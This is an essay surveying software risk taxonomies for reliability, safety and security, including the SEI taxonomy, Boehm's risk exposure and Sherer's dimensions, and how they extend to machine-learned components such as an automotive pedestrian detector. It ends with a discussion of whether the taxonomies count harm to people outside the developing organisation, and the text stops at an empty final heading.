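# Software risk taxonomies for reliability, safety and security, and how they extend to machine learning

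## Risk taxonomies, and what changes when behaviour is learned

A software risk taxonomy sorts the things that can go wrong with software, or with its development, into named categories. Software engineers have written such taxonomies since at least the early 1990s. Some cover the ways a project can exceed its budget or miss its deadline, while others trace how a fault inside a system leads to a failure that users notice. Reliability, safety and security each have their own tradition. Engineers developed most of these taxonomies for programs that people wrote instruction by instruction. Machine learning components get their behaviour from examples instead, and some of the old categories fit them better than others.

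Carr, Konda and colleagues (1993) built one of the early schemes for finding software risks at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Taxonomy-Based Risk Identification*, they argued that the staff of a software project usually know most of its risks already, often only as an unease or a doubt, but that little of this reaches the managers. With a list of categories, an interviewer can ask about every area of the work, including those nobody worries about.

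Categories also give people a common vocabulary for assigning responsibility. Zhao's (2026) essay *此安全非彼安全* discusses the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. Zhao imagines a developer who claims that a self-driving car has a countermeasure for every hazard the developer has listed. An attacker then bypasses the check that software updates are genuine and installs one that changes a threshold in the car's perception system, so the claim no longer holds. Zhao argues that reviewers who classify this as a general *anquan* problem may ask only whether the search for hazards was thorough, and never request an analysis of possible attackers or evidence about the update check. The example is hypothetical, but it seems right that when a risk has no category of its own, people can easily fail to make anyone responsible for it.

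A taxonomy's usefulness depends partly on what it sorts by. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, many schemes mix risks with their causes and with the mechanisms through which people encounter them. For example, the risk may be that members of a protected group get systematically worse outcomes, the mechanism a service that works less well for them, and the cause training data in which they hardly appear. Listing all three side by side counts one problem several times. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications of large language models, recommends dividing risks into separate categories only where they call for different countermeasures.

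A taxonomy alone contains no estimate of how likely a risk is and no plan for dealing with it. The SEI's sequence starts with identifying risks, followed by analysis, planning, tracking and control. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, also distinguishes risk assessment, a systematic method for identifying, evaluating and reporting the risks of a system, from risk management, an organisation's continuing process for handling all the risks it faces. For a car with automatic brakes, the taxonomy supplies the heading "brakes without cause". Risk assessment is estimating how often that happens and how serious the consequences are, and risk management is deciding who fixes it and how much of the risk to accept.

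### Risk and hazard

In engineering, risk combines probability and severity. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wording, the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood. The US Department of Defense's standard for military systems, *System Safety* (2012), has nearly the same definition. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm to people, property or the environment. Ice on a bridge is a hazard, and the risk depends on how many cars cross, how fast they go and how high the bridge is above the water. Some newer definitions of harm are wider. For example, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also includes undesirable effects on society and on the outcome of a mission.

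When severity and probability both have numbers, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. An accident that would cost $1 million and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening this year carries an expected loss of $1,000. But severity often has no agreed price, and the Department of Defense uses a grid instead. Its four severity categories run from catastrophic (such as a death or a loss of at least $10 million) down to negligible. Its probability levels run from frequent to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million, with a further level for hazards that designers have eliminated. A catastrophic mishap with a remote probability counts as a serious risk, and so does a marginal one that happens frequently. These rankings are judgements, and a military programme can use its own grid with formal approval. Both methods require a probability, and Khlaaf regards finding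 one for systems built on machine learning as an open problem.

### Reliability, safety and security

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the classical definitions of reliability, safety and security. A system's function is what people intend it to do. The functional specification describes that function, and service is correct when it implements the function. Reliability is "continuity of correct service". Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment, where catastrophic means that the harm exceeds the benefit of correct service by orders of magnitude or more. Security combines confidentiality (nobody obtains information without authorisation), integrity (nobody alters the system without authorisation) and availability (the system is ready for authorised uses, and only for those).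 The Department of Defense defines safety more broadly, since its severity scale includes damage below $100,000.

A system can have some of these properties and lack others. A car that never starts is unreliable but safe, as long as nobody needs it to reach a hospital. A factory press that closes every four seconds as specified, even when a hand is underneath, is reliable but dangerous. A car that drives perfectly but opens its doors to anyone with a copied radio code is reliable and safe on the road, but insecure.

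Khlaaf insists that safety cannot mean meeting the specification, because a system can do harm by meeting it, as the press illustrates. Her own example is an automated car that must move into the correct lane before a turn, which is a functional requirement. The car also needs a safety requirement, for instance that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force other road users to brake, accelerate or corner harder than a set limit.

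Khlaaf separates safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety protects the environment from the system, and security protects the system from its environment, which often contains an adversary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates them by intent, with safety covering unintentional harm and security covering deliberate harm. The two definitions agree on most cases, but a fraudster who uses a working chatbot to write convincing letters creates a safety problem by direction and a security problem by intent. A power surge that corrupts a hospital's records is the reverse, because it damages the system and nobody intended it. Direction is probably the easier test to apply, because an engineer can usually see which side was damaged long before anyone establishes a motive. A single incident can still involve both kinds of risk, as when the malicious update in Zhao's example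 harms the car's software and then the people in front of the car.

### How a learned component is made

A programmer ordinarily works from a specification, which states what a component must do. People can use it to judge whether the component's behaviour is correct. A learned component is a part of a software system whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing it out.

An automatic emergency brake for pedestrians might combine handwritten code with one learned component, a pedestrian detector. A radar at the front of the car picks up objects, and handwritten code calculates how many seconds remain before a collision. If there are only a few, the code passes the current camera image to the detector, which returns a box around each person it finds, with a confidence score. More handwritten code compares the score with a threshold and applies the brakes if the score is high enough.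 The detector has no direct connection to the brakes, so its errors can cause harm only through the code around it.

This car maker is imaginary, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a real demonstrator with the same layout, which runs in a simulator. The system uses the camera when a collision is less than four seconds away. It also has two extra checks between the detector and the brakes. A second model rejects images unlike the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. The developers identified two categories of hazard. The system might miss a pedestrian, which is very severe, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone, which can also kill and which the driver cannot counteract.

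To make the detector, developers collect images and have people draw a box around every pedestrian in them. These labelled images are the training data. The detector starts as a mathematical function $f_\theta$ with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters $\theta$. Fitting, or training, is a search for parameters that make the function's answers match the labels as closely as possible on average:

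$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $L$ is a penalty that grows as the answer gets further from the label. The developers choose the form of the function, the penalty and the data, and a computer finds the parameters.

A model can learn details peculiar to its training images, so a good score on those images is weak evidence that it will work on others. Developers therefore test on held-out data, which they did not use to fit the model. Borg and colleagues simulated eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, 4,928 in all, and split the scenarios by figure. They used three figures for the development data, two for the developers' own tests and three for a separate final verification set. The only child was in the verification set, so the final check measured how well the detector recognises a child after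 training on images without any.

Held-out accuracy is a fair guide to performance on the road only if conditions on the road resemble the held-out data. Tan and colleagues point out that they often do not. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use. Suppose the imaginary detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. It misses 3.8% on a test set with one night image in ten. The same detector misses 11% in a car that encounters half its pedestrians at night.

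### What the older taxonomies take for granted

Taxonomies from the era of handwritten programs assume that someone has written down what the software should do, that an engineer can trace its behaviour to its code, and that its behaviour changes only when somebody changes the program. Learned components weaken all three assumptions, though not equally.

Learned behaviour causes the most trouble for the written specification. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) found that ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, presupposes complete safety requirements for each component. They asked, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People learn such categories partly from examples, and no list of rules captures them fully, which is much of the reason for using machine learning.

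One reply is that the training data are the specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls them an implicit specification, while granting that it is not mathematically precise. Salay and Czarnecki reject training data as a substitute for a specification, and they seem to be right. A specification covers a potentially infinite range of cases, including ones nobody has collected, whereas a training set is a finite sample that is not guaranteed to be representative and may contain few of the rare dangerous cases. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) notes that specifications for annotation are missing too, so annotators may have to decide alone whether to draw a box around a person on a poster or a leg behind a parked van.

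Some requirements for learned behaviour can still be specified. Borg and colleagues specified that their system must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and that the detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) likewise said that teams have high-level metrics for safety or comfort, but called them "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification". For example, a detector that misses one pedestrian can still meet the 7% limit, although anyone looking at the picture would call the answer wrong. The 2004 taxonomy partly allows for this, since Avižienis and colleagues recognised that a specification can be faulty and that a service can comply with it and still fail.

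The second assumption is that misbehaviour can be traced to the code. When a conventional program misbehaves, an engineer can in principle find the lines responsible, and a reviewer can read them before the product ships. According to Khlaaf, the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Most detectors of this kind are neural networks, and reading a network's parameters does not show why it overlooked someone.

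Salay and Czarnecki put numbers on the damage. They worked out what share of the software checks in ISO 26262 would still apply, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly:

| Situation | Verification methods still applicable | Testing methods still applicable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

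An opaque component can therefore still be tested if somebody can say what it should do, but most of the review methods can no longer be used on it. The figures count methods and do not measure how much each one improves safety. The loss affects only part of the braking system. The code that calculates the time to collision is still readable, and it can still fail because of ordinary coding errors. Khlaaf mentions a case in which one such error, an invalid numerical value, led to uncontrolled acceleration.

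Avižienis and colleagues class every modification of a system in use as maintenance, and treat maintenance as a form of development. Retraining fits this definition, but it can change behaviour in ways nobody chose. When the car maker adds a thousand images of cyclists and retrains the detector, its answers can change on images unrelated to cyclists, even if the handwritten code is unchanged. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* warned that such changes can also spread, because other parts of the system depend on the model. If a component kept learning while in use, its behaviour could change without anyone even deciding to retrain it.

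The assumption holds exactly for a detector shipped with fixed parameters, because the same image gets the same answer every time, but the traffic it encounters changes. Salay and Czarnecki list drift, in which the inputs in operation gradually depart from those in the training set, among the problems that remain unsolved in general. Conventional software can also become outdated. A payroll program is wrong the day after a tax reform, but its maintainers can point to the clause in the specification that needs rewriting. When people start riding electric scooters, the detector's developers have no such clause to look up. They see the change as a higher miss rate, provided they are still collecting and labelling images from the road.

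## Taxonomies of software project risk

A project risk is the chance and size of a loss to a software project or to the organisation that builds the software. Typical losses are delay, overspending and a product that the customer rejects. The chance that the imaginary car maker will miss the launch date for its emergency brake is a project risk, even if the brake works well. Taxonomies of project risk therefore cover contracts, staffing and office politics as well as code.

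### The SEI taxonomy

Carr and colleagues divided the risks of software development into three classes. Product engineering is the technical work on the product. Development environment covers the methods, tools and working conditions of the people who do that work. Program constraints are factors that local managers cannot directly control, such as the budget or the terms of the contract. The classes contain 13 elements, and the elements contain 64 attributes:

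| Class | Element | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Product engineering | Requirements | stability, completeness, clarity, validity, feasibility, precedent, scale |
| | Design | functionality, difficulty, interfaces, performance, testability, hardware constraints, non-developmental software |
| | Code and unit test | feasibility, testing, coding/implementation |
| | Integration and test | environment, product, system |
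| | Engineering specialties | maintainability, reliability, safety, security, human factors, specifications |
| Development environment | Development process | formality, suitability, process control, familiarity, product control |
| | Development system | capacity, suitability, usability, familiarity, reliability, system support, deliverability |
| | Management process | planning, project organisation, management experience, program interfaces |
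| | Management methods | monitoring, personnel management, quality assurance, configuration management |
| | Work environment | quality attitude, cooperation, communication, morale |
| Program constraints | Resources | schedule, staff, budget, facilities |
| | Contract | type of contract, restrictions, dependencies |
| | Program interfaces | customer, associate contractors, subcontractors, prime contractor, corporate management, vendors, politics |

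Each attribute has a short definition. Precedent, for example, concerns capabilities that nobody has built successfully before, or that are new to the company. Even when such a capability is feasible, managers may underestimate the work and commit to too small a budget. Non-developmental software is software that the project buys or reuses, which may only roughly fit its requirements. Morale covers problems from low enthusiasm to anger that leads someone to sabotage the project. A few names occur twice with different meanings. Under engineering specialties, reliability is a property of the product, but under development system it means that compilers and other tools work when developers need them.

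Carr and colleagues put the product's reliability, safety and security under engineering specialties. They kept these apart from the other requirements mainly because the specialists who handle them may not work on the project full time. A separate heading helps managers remember to call them in.

The categories came mainly from the experience of SEI staff on civilian and military projects, and partly from published literature and computer analysis of texts about software. Some of them overlap. If low morale makes programmers resign, for example, the project becomes short of staff and falls behind schedule, and the taxonomy has separate attributes for morale, staffing and schedule. This overlap does little harm in an interview, where the aim is to get someone to mention the problem at all, but it matters more when people count risks by category, as the SEI later did.

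### From attributes to interview questions

The SEI's questionnaire has 194 numbered questions, with at least one for each attribute. Some have follow-up questions that depend on whether the answer was yes or no. Some also have cues, which list topics the answer might cover.

The questions on performance, an attribute of design, are typical. In question 22, the interviewer asks whether there are any problems with performance. The participants answer freely before the interviewer goes through the cues, which include throughput, response time and access to databases. In question 23, the interviewer asks whether anyone has done a performance analysis. If the answer is yes, the interviewer asks how confident the participants are in the analysis and whether they have a model for tracking performance through design and implementation. If the answer is no, there is no written follow-up, but the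 interviewer must still explore what problems the missing analysis could cause.

Suppose the car maker's developers answer yes to question 23. When the interviewer asks how confident they are, one of them admits that the analysis assumed a faster processor than the one in the car. An interviewer using a plain checklist would have recorded the yes without asking about confidence.

Interviewers delete questions that do not apply, such as those about subcontractors when a project has none. They ask the rest in order but let people digress. Carr and colleagues accepted that a completely fixed interview might give more reliable data for comparing projects, but they preferred a looser one so that people could raise problems peculiar to their own project.

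The SEI also held separate interviews with technical leads, developers, support staff such as testers, and project management. Each group had at most five members, and no member reported to another. During the field tests, the presence of a superior always inhibited subordinates, even in organisations whose staff believed they communicated openly. After the questions, the participants agreed on a taxonomy element for each issue and merged duplicates. The project manager received the only copy of the results, without names, because people in many organisations assume that a project with a list of risks must be in trouble.

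### What the field tests could show

Carr and colleagues ran 15 field tests in 11 organisations, on projects that included satellite software, command-and-control systems and information systems. Ten of the projects were between their preliminary and critical design reviews, and two were in maintenance.

All the project managers and most of the other participants thought the method was worth their time. As far as they could tell, the interviews brought up every risk that people had already reported to management, plus some issues that surprised the managers. Participants who had been through other methods said those took longer and produced less interesting results, or seemed to miss more.

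This is fairly good evidence that managers learn from the interviews, since a manager knows whether something came as a surprise. It is much weaker evidence that the interviews find all the risks, or that the risks they find are real. Participants can notice that an interview missed a risk only if they have thought of that risk themselves. Some of the surprises may have been false alarms, and Carr and colleagues left judging the validity of the risks to future work. They also did not report which projects later ran into trouble, or whether the interviews had identified the cause. The team refined the method after each of the 15 tests, so the tests were not repeated trials of one method.

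### What the recorded risks were about

The SEI later collected results from dozens of risk assessments and field tests. Higuera and Haimes (1996) published them as percentages in *Software Risk Management*, without identifying any client. Of the three classes, product engineering accounted for 30% of the recorded risks, the development environment for 33% and program constraints for 37%. The shares varied much more among the elements. By then the SEI had also changed the customer from an attribute to an element.

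| Element | Share of its class | Share of all recorded risks |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 53% | 16% |
| Resources | 43% | 16% |
| Customer | 39% | 14% |
| Management process | 37% | 12% |
| Engineering specialties | 4% | 1% |

Within engineering specialties, safety accounted for 8% of the risks and security for 25%. Multiplying the shares at the three levels gives their place in the whole collection:

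$$\text{safety: } 0.30 \times 0.04 \times 0.08 \approx 0.001$$

$$\text{security: } 0.30 \times 0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.003$$

About one recorded risk in 1,000 therefore concerned safety, and about three in 1,000 concerned security. Higuera and Haimes give no figure for the product's reliability, but its share was presumably close to zero, because the other attributes of engineering specialties add up to 100%. By the same calculation, staffing made up about 8% of all recorded risks, about 80 times the share for safety. Unreliable development tools made up about six in 1,000, more than safety and security combined.

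These shares measure what people paid attention to, not how dangerous the risks are. The interviewers were looking for anything that might jeopardise the successful completion of the project, so interviewees might not think to mention a defect that could injure someone outside the project years after delivery. Only seven of the 194 questions concern the product's reliability, safety or security, the same number as for staff alone.

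Interviews in the 1993 field tests lasted two and a half hours and often did not cover the whole questionnaire, so different groups started in different places. Specialty engineers, who probably knew most about safety, started with the development environment class, which does not include safety. If later assessments followed the same pattern, some safety risks may have gone unrecorded because the interview ended before reaching the safety questions.

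The percentages also count every risk once, regardless of severity, so a brake that might fail on the motorway counts the same as a customer who is slow to approve documents. Higuera and Haimes include severity in their definition of risk, yet they call requirements, management process, resources and the customer the four most critical sources of risk. The counts support only the claim that these four came up most often, in about 58% of cases.

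### Risk exposure and the top ten

Boehm (1991), in *Software Risk Management*, proposed a way to take the size of a loss into account. At TRW, a defence contractor, and elsewhere, he had noticed that successful project managers weighed potential losses by their probability, usually without calling it risk management. His term for this expected loss was risk exposure:

$$RE = P(UO) \times L(UO)$$

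Here $P(UO)$ is the probability of an unsatisfactory outcome, and $L(UO)$ is the loss to the parties affected if it happens. What counts as unsatisfactory depends on the party. Customers and developers dislike late and expensive projects, users dislike products that are unreliable or do the wrong thing, and maintainers dislike badly built software.

Boehm's main example is a satellite experiment worth $20 million. The scientists writing its software understand the experiment but are casual about programming. The manager estimates a 40% chance of an error that would ruin the experiment, so the exposure is $8 million. Helping the scientists use better methods would cost nothing extra and reduce the probability to 10%, leaving an exposure of $2 million. An independent contractor could check the software for $500,000 and reduce the probability to 4%. The remaining exposure would be $800,000,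 or $1.3 million with the fee, so hiring the contractor is the better choice.

The choice depends on the estimates. The scientists would not need the contractor if they could reduce their own error probability below 6.5%, or if the experiment were cheap enough. Boehm puts the break-even point at a loss of $13 million, but this seems to be a mistake, because it keeps the cost of the contractor option at $1.3 million even though a smaller loss would reduce that cost too. Setting the two options equal gives $0.10L = 0.04L + 0.5$, where $L$ is the possible loss in millions of dollars, so the contractor is not worthwhile when the possible loss is below about $8.3 million.

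Most managers cannot estimate probabilities this precisely. Boehm suggests that, to rank risks, they can rate probability and loss from 0 to 10 and multiply the two ratings. In the satellite project, monitoring software that reports an unsafe condition as safe gets 5 for probability and 9 for loss, an exposure of 45. The opposite error, a false alarm, gets the same probability rating but has an exposure of only 15. This method can rank a danger near the top of a project's list, but only if someone has identified it.

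Nobody in the example knows whether the features that protect the software against faults will make it too slow, so the probability rating ranges from 4 to 8 and the exposure from 28 to 56. When such uncertainty is the main problem, Boehm recommends gathering more information, for instance by building a prototype and measuring its speed.

Multiplied ratings can also understate rare disasters. On a scale that stops at 10, the worst possible loss counts only ten times as much as a loss rated 1, while the Department of Defense's severity categories cover losses that differ more than a hundredfold. A manager who has dollar estimates should use those instead.

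Boehm also published a list of the ten main sources of risk in software projects, from a survey of several experienced project managers. He paired each with techniques for dealing with it. Most of the items have a rough equivalent among the SEI's attributes:

| Risk | Some suggested remedies | Nearest SEI attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Personnel shortfalls | hiring top talent, cross-training | staff |
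| 2. Unrealistic schedules and budgets | estimates from several sources, incremental development | schedule, budget |
| 3. Wrong functions and properties | user surveys, prototypes | validity |
| 4. Wrong user interface | prototypes, task analysis | human factors |
| 5. Gold-plating (features nobody needs) | cost-benefit analysis | none |
| 6. Continual changes in requirements | a high threshold for changes | stability |
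| 7. Poor components from outside | benchmarks, inspections | non-developmental software |
| 8. Poor work by outside contractors | reference checks, audits before the contract | subcontractors |
| 9. Software too slow for real-time use | simulation, benchmarks | performance |
| 10. Straining the limits of computer science | technical analysis, prototypes | precedent |

Boehm's ten-item list is short enough for a manager to go through at the start of every review meeting, and Boehm recommends doing so monthly on projects with more than 20 people. Each item appears with its current rank, its previous rank and its number of months on the list, so the manager can easily see which problems are getting worse. The SEI's 64 attributes are too many for that, but an interviewer who works through them is less likely to overlook an unusual risk. None of Boehm's ten items is specifically about safety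 or security. The third comes closest, since wrong properties could include inadequate security.

### Where risks come from and when they appear

Sherer (1995), in *The three dimensions of software risk*, sorted risks by origin into technical, organisational and environmental dimensions. Technical risks come from uncertainty about the task and the procedures for carrying it out. Organisational risks come from poor communication and organisational structure. Environmental risks come from changing surroundings and from problems in relationships with outside developers or users. Sherer argued that future work should concentrate on the organisational and environmental dimensions, including the cultural changes that come with a new information system.

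Another scheme divides software risk into development, use and maintainability, according to the stage at which the risk causes trouble. It therefore combines easily with the three origins. Jain and Dey, in *A Life-Cycle Taxonomy for Assessing Software Development Risks*, trace the scheme to Sherer's 1993 work and to work by Boehm and by Clemens. If a hospital installs a new system for recording medication and the nurses keep using paper because nobody has explained the system to them, that is an organisational risk in use. If the only supplier who understands the code goes bankrupt, the hospital has an environmental risk in maintenance.

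Sorting risks by stage draws attention to the years after delivery, which take up little of the SEI questionnaire. Its three questions on maintainability, for example, cover design, documentation and whether maintenance staff take part early enough. Boehm also recognises later risks, such as untrained maintenance staff, a difficult switch from the old system and too little money for repairs. But he describes development risks as the main topic of his article, and his top ten focus on them.

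### What these approaches draw attention to

*Attention Shaping and Software Risk* (Lyytinen, Mathiassen and Ropponen, 1998) examines how risk management approaches direct managers' attention. It describes a development project as a combination of tasks, structure, technology and actors, and a risk as a state in which these do not fit together. For example, a company whose branches each take their own bookings might buy software designed for one central booking office. This is a risk even if the software and the branches each work well on their own.

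Lyytinen and colleagues used this model to compare Boehm's approach with three others. McFarlan's treats an organisation's projects as a portfolio, Davis's fits the method to the circumstances, and Alter and Ginzberg's concerns the introduction of new systems. The four approaches differed significantly in their accounts of the manager's role and the actions available. Lyytinen and colleagues advise managers to learn the limitations of each approach and to combine the approaches.

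This comparison covers only Boehm's scheme among those described here, but the idea of mismatch is useful for the others too. Some of the SEI's attributes describe a mismatch directly, such as familiarity, which concerns whether the staff have experience with the tools they must use. But most attributes describe a single part of a project, so an interviewer who goes through them in order could hear about the booking software and the branches an hour apart without connecting the two.

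Jain and Dey object instead that existing models identify a project's risks only once and do not analyse them phase by phase. This seems only partly fair to the SEI. Carr and colleagues recommended that developers repeat the interviews at major milestones, because old risks disappear and new ones arise. The categories do stay the same throughout, although interviewers can delete questions that do not suit the current phase. Jain and Dey would link risks to particular phases and resolve them before the next phase begins. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether this works better.

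Later surveys gave results much like Boehm's. Jain and Dey report that in 1998 Keil and colleagues identified 11 risk factors common to panels of software project managers in different parts of the world. The factors include weak commitment from top management, misunderstood requirements and conflict between user departments. Only one, the introduction of new technology, is mainly about technology, and none is about safety or security. The agreement between surveys makes it more likely that problems with people and requirements are what delay projects. It provides little evidence about how dangerous the finished software is, because the surveys repeatedly asked people who were responsible for finishing it.

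In *Software Risk Management*, an excerpt from a 1992 article, Charette (2004) complained that few approaches dealt with both the process of building software and the product. He said almost none assessed the reasons for using software, because people thought this was outside a project manager's job. The SEI taxonomy, published in 1993, covers both process and product, but none of its 194 questions asks whether the system should be built or how it might harm people outside the project. The closest is question 8, which asks only whether some requirements may fail to specify what the customer really wants.

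## Whose losses the taxonomies count

The SEI's narrow questions are typical of the field, according to Tan and colleagues. They argue that people who assess software risk have mainly counted harm to the developing organisation. Affected parties, meaning people other than the developer and its customer whom the software can harm, have received much less attention. The argument runs roughly as follows:

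1. Researchers usually study the risks of information systems from the organisation's point of view, so a bad consequence is noteworthy to them if it threatens the organisation.
2. Sherer's taxonomy contains 12 risks. Only one of them, safety, covers the effects of the software on its users, society or the environment.
3. The SEI taxonomy contains 64 risks. Only two of them, safety and human factors, cover risks to users.
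4. Software risk assessment has therefore concentrated largely on risks to the organisation.
5. Machine learning has made harm to affected communities more likely and more severe, and has added risks that come from learned behaviour. Developers therefore need a taxonomy that covers this harm.

The counts in steps 2 and 3 are about 8% and 3%. But two taxonomies cannot represent the field, and a category's share of a list does not show how much attention people pay to it. For step 5, Tan and colleagues cite incidents and studies of particular systems, but no figures on how often software harmed people before and after machine learning spread. Step 5 is plausible because learned components make many more decisions than they used to. The first four steps do not depend on it.

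The best evidence for step 1 is a literature survey that Tan and colleagues cite. Sherer and Alter (2004), in *Information Systems Risks and Risk Factors*, reviewed 46 articles, mostly from three leading information systems journals. Of these, 38 dealt with projects and 12 with systems in operation, with four counted in both groups. They complained that this emphasis on software developers' concerns leaves managers with too little guidance on systems in use.

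The survey only partly supports Tan and colleagues. It covers business journals, which would be unlikely to publish an article on aircraft software. An article about a system in operation can also deal only with the owner's losses, for instance from a security breach. Seven of the 46 articles either left risk undefined or used another word, such as "problem", so it may be hard to tell whose losses they concern.

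Sherer (1997), in *The Risky Business of Managing Information Systems*, described the risks that information systems managers face as possible economic or even physical loss "to their businesses". She interviewed a senior manager at each of three organisations, one of them an 800-bed hospital. According to the hospital's manager, the major risks were that physicians would not use new technology, that cost cuts would make it hard to keep the technology current, and that a merger might make new systems pointless. Harm to a patient from a faulty system was not among them, though other people at the hospital were presumably responsible for patient safety.

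### How the SEI defined safety

The pattern looks even stronger in the SEI's own wording than in Tan and colleagues' count. Carr and colleagues define the safety attribute as the difficulty of implementing the safety requirements allocated to the software and of demonstrating that the software meets them. They warn that a full demonstration may be impossible until the system is installed and running. These are problems for the project, because a team that cannot demonstrate safety may deliver late or fail to get its product accepted.

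The interview questions follow the same definition. The interviewer asks whether the software has any safety requirements and, if so, whether the participants expect difficulty meeting them (question 66) and whether it will be difficult to verify that the software meets them (question 67). Neither question is about whether the requirements are adequate.

Suppose the imaginary car maker has a requirement about missed pedestrians but none about braking when no pedestrian is there. Its developers could truthfully answer that they expect no difficulty, and the interviewer would record no safety risk, even though the car might brake for a traffic cone with a lorry close behind. A team with no safety requirements would answer no to question 66, which has no written follow-up for that answer.

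The SEI treats human factors similarly. This attribute covers understanding where people will use the system and getting different groups of customers and users to agree on what they expect from it. A confusing display could lead a nurse to give the wrong dose, but the SEI describes the risk as the team struggling to agree on the display or to meet the requirements for it.

As worded, none of the 64 attributes lists harm to people outside the project as a loss in its own right. More than two could lead to such harm, though, because an unreliable pacemaker or an insecure medical database can hurt people, and the SEI has attributes for reliability and security. Tan and colleagues' figure of two seems to mix counting by wording with counting by possible consequences. The wording is probably the better guide to what an interviewer will hear about.

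The SEI's staff understood the wider meaning of safety. Carr and colleagues' glossary defines it as the degree to which the software minimises the potential for hazardous conditions during its mission. A team that has trouble meeting safety requirements also endangers the people those requirements exist to protect, which is a partial defence of the taxonomy, but it applies only to harm that someone has already written a requirement about.

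Higuera and Haimes, whose version of the taxonomy Tan and colleagues counted, also take a broader view elsewhere in their report. Their definition of risk does not specify who suffers the adverse effects. They make the software risk manager responsible for ensuring that if a system fails, it fails safely, for example by shutting down. Their example of a risk that people overlook at the start of a project is a city council that decides to build high-rise flats without considering that they might become a slum and attract crime. The residents would suffer most. But the taxonomy has no category for harm to outsiders.

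### Harm to others in safety engineering

Safety engineers have long counted death, injury and environmental damage, including damage that software causes. The Department of Defense's severity scale, for example, starts with death. In *A Methodology for Exposing Software Safety Risk in Early Development Phases*, Layman, Basili and Zelkowitz (2012) applied their method to NASA's Constellation human spaceflight programme. They define a safety risk as a condition that can injure, sicken or kill personnel, or damage equipment, property or the environment, a definition that does not include late delivery.

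In *Understanding and managing risk in software systems*, Fletcher, Jansma and colleagues likewise developed a risk assessment method specifically for software, including safety-critical software. They tried it on their own toolset and on a network firewall. Neither could easily injure anyone, so the paper provides weaker evidence than the NASA work does that software risk assessors paid attention to physical harm.

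Tan and colleagues acknowledge part of this history, noting that risk assessment has long been used in nuclear power, civil aviation and the transport of hazardous materials, and that harm from software is not new. Their claim fits project-risk taxonomies well, but it is too broad to describe all work on software risk.

NASA's definition covers harm to bodies, property and the environment, so it still leaves out the harm to a person whom recruitment software wrongly rejects. The company that wrote the software probably never employed a safety engineer, because nobody thought of recruitment as dangerous. Its project managers would have had a list of threats to the delivery date, which might have been the only list of risks.

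### The case for counting the developer's losses

The organisational view has a reasonable defence. The developer is the one who can change the software, hire testers or postpone the launch, so a list for its managers should contain problems they can act on. Harm to outsiders also tends to cost the developer money through compensation, fines or lost sales. Tan and colleagues call this organisational risk, and one of their examples is a company that the public criticised for its search engine's answer to a question about India's ugliest language.

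It makes sense to give the list to the developer, who can act on it. But the developer can also act on other people's losses, so this doesn't justify leaving them out. A stronger argument is that the developer eventually pays for the harm it causes to others. If a company paid for all of that harm, it would only need to count its own losses.

How well this works depends on how much of the harm returns. Suppose a defect in the emergency brake has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm to people outside the company. The expected harm is

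$$0.01 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

dollars a year. A fix that removes the defect's risk would cost $20,000 a year, so it is clearly worthwhile for everyone taken together. But if the car maker pays only 5% of the harm, its own expected loss is $5,000 a year, and a company that counts only its own losses will refuse the fix. More generally, it will pay for the fix only if

$$s \times p \times H > c$$

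where $s$ is the share of the harm that it pays, $p$ is the yearly probability, $H$ is the harm and $c$ is the yearly cost of the fix. With these numbers, the company has to bear more than 20% of the harm before the fix saves it money.

If an accident also damaged the car maker's reputation enough to cost it more than $1.5 million in lost profits, its expected loss would exceed $20,000 and it would choose the fix. Profits would fall this way only if buyers learned about the accident and blamed the brake, which is less likely if the police report that the driver failed to stop. Stricter liability would help too, but a small supplier with $500,000 in assets and no insurance cannot pay more than 5% of a $10 million loss, whatever a court decides.

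The same problem affects the order in which managers deal with risks. Suppose the car maker also has a 10% chance of paying a $100,000 penalty for late delivery, an expected loss of $10,000. The penalty ranks above the defective brake on a list of the company's own losses, but if the list counted everybody's losses, the brake would rank first, with an expected loss about ten times as large. Boehm's formula for risk exposure would allow managers to count everybody's losses, but the parties he discusses do not include bystanders such as pedestrians.

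Sometimes the organisation does bear nearly all the loss. Tan and colleagues describe a real estate company whose automated system bought more than 6,000 houses after its model forecast prices inaccurately during the COVID-19 pandemic. The company lost over $420 million, and the harm fell mostly on the company itself. Anyone using a taxonomy of organisational losses would have given that risk plenty of weight. A company can also suffer losses when its system harms no one, if the public believes the system is dangerous. The developer's losses can be larger or smaller than the harm to others, so they are a poor substitute for estimating that harm directly.

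### Current definitions of risk

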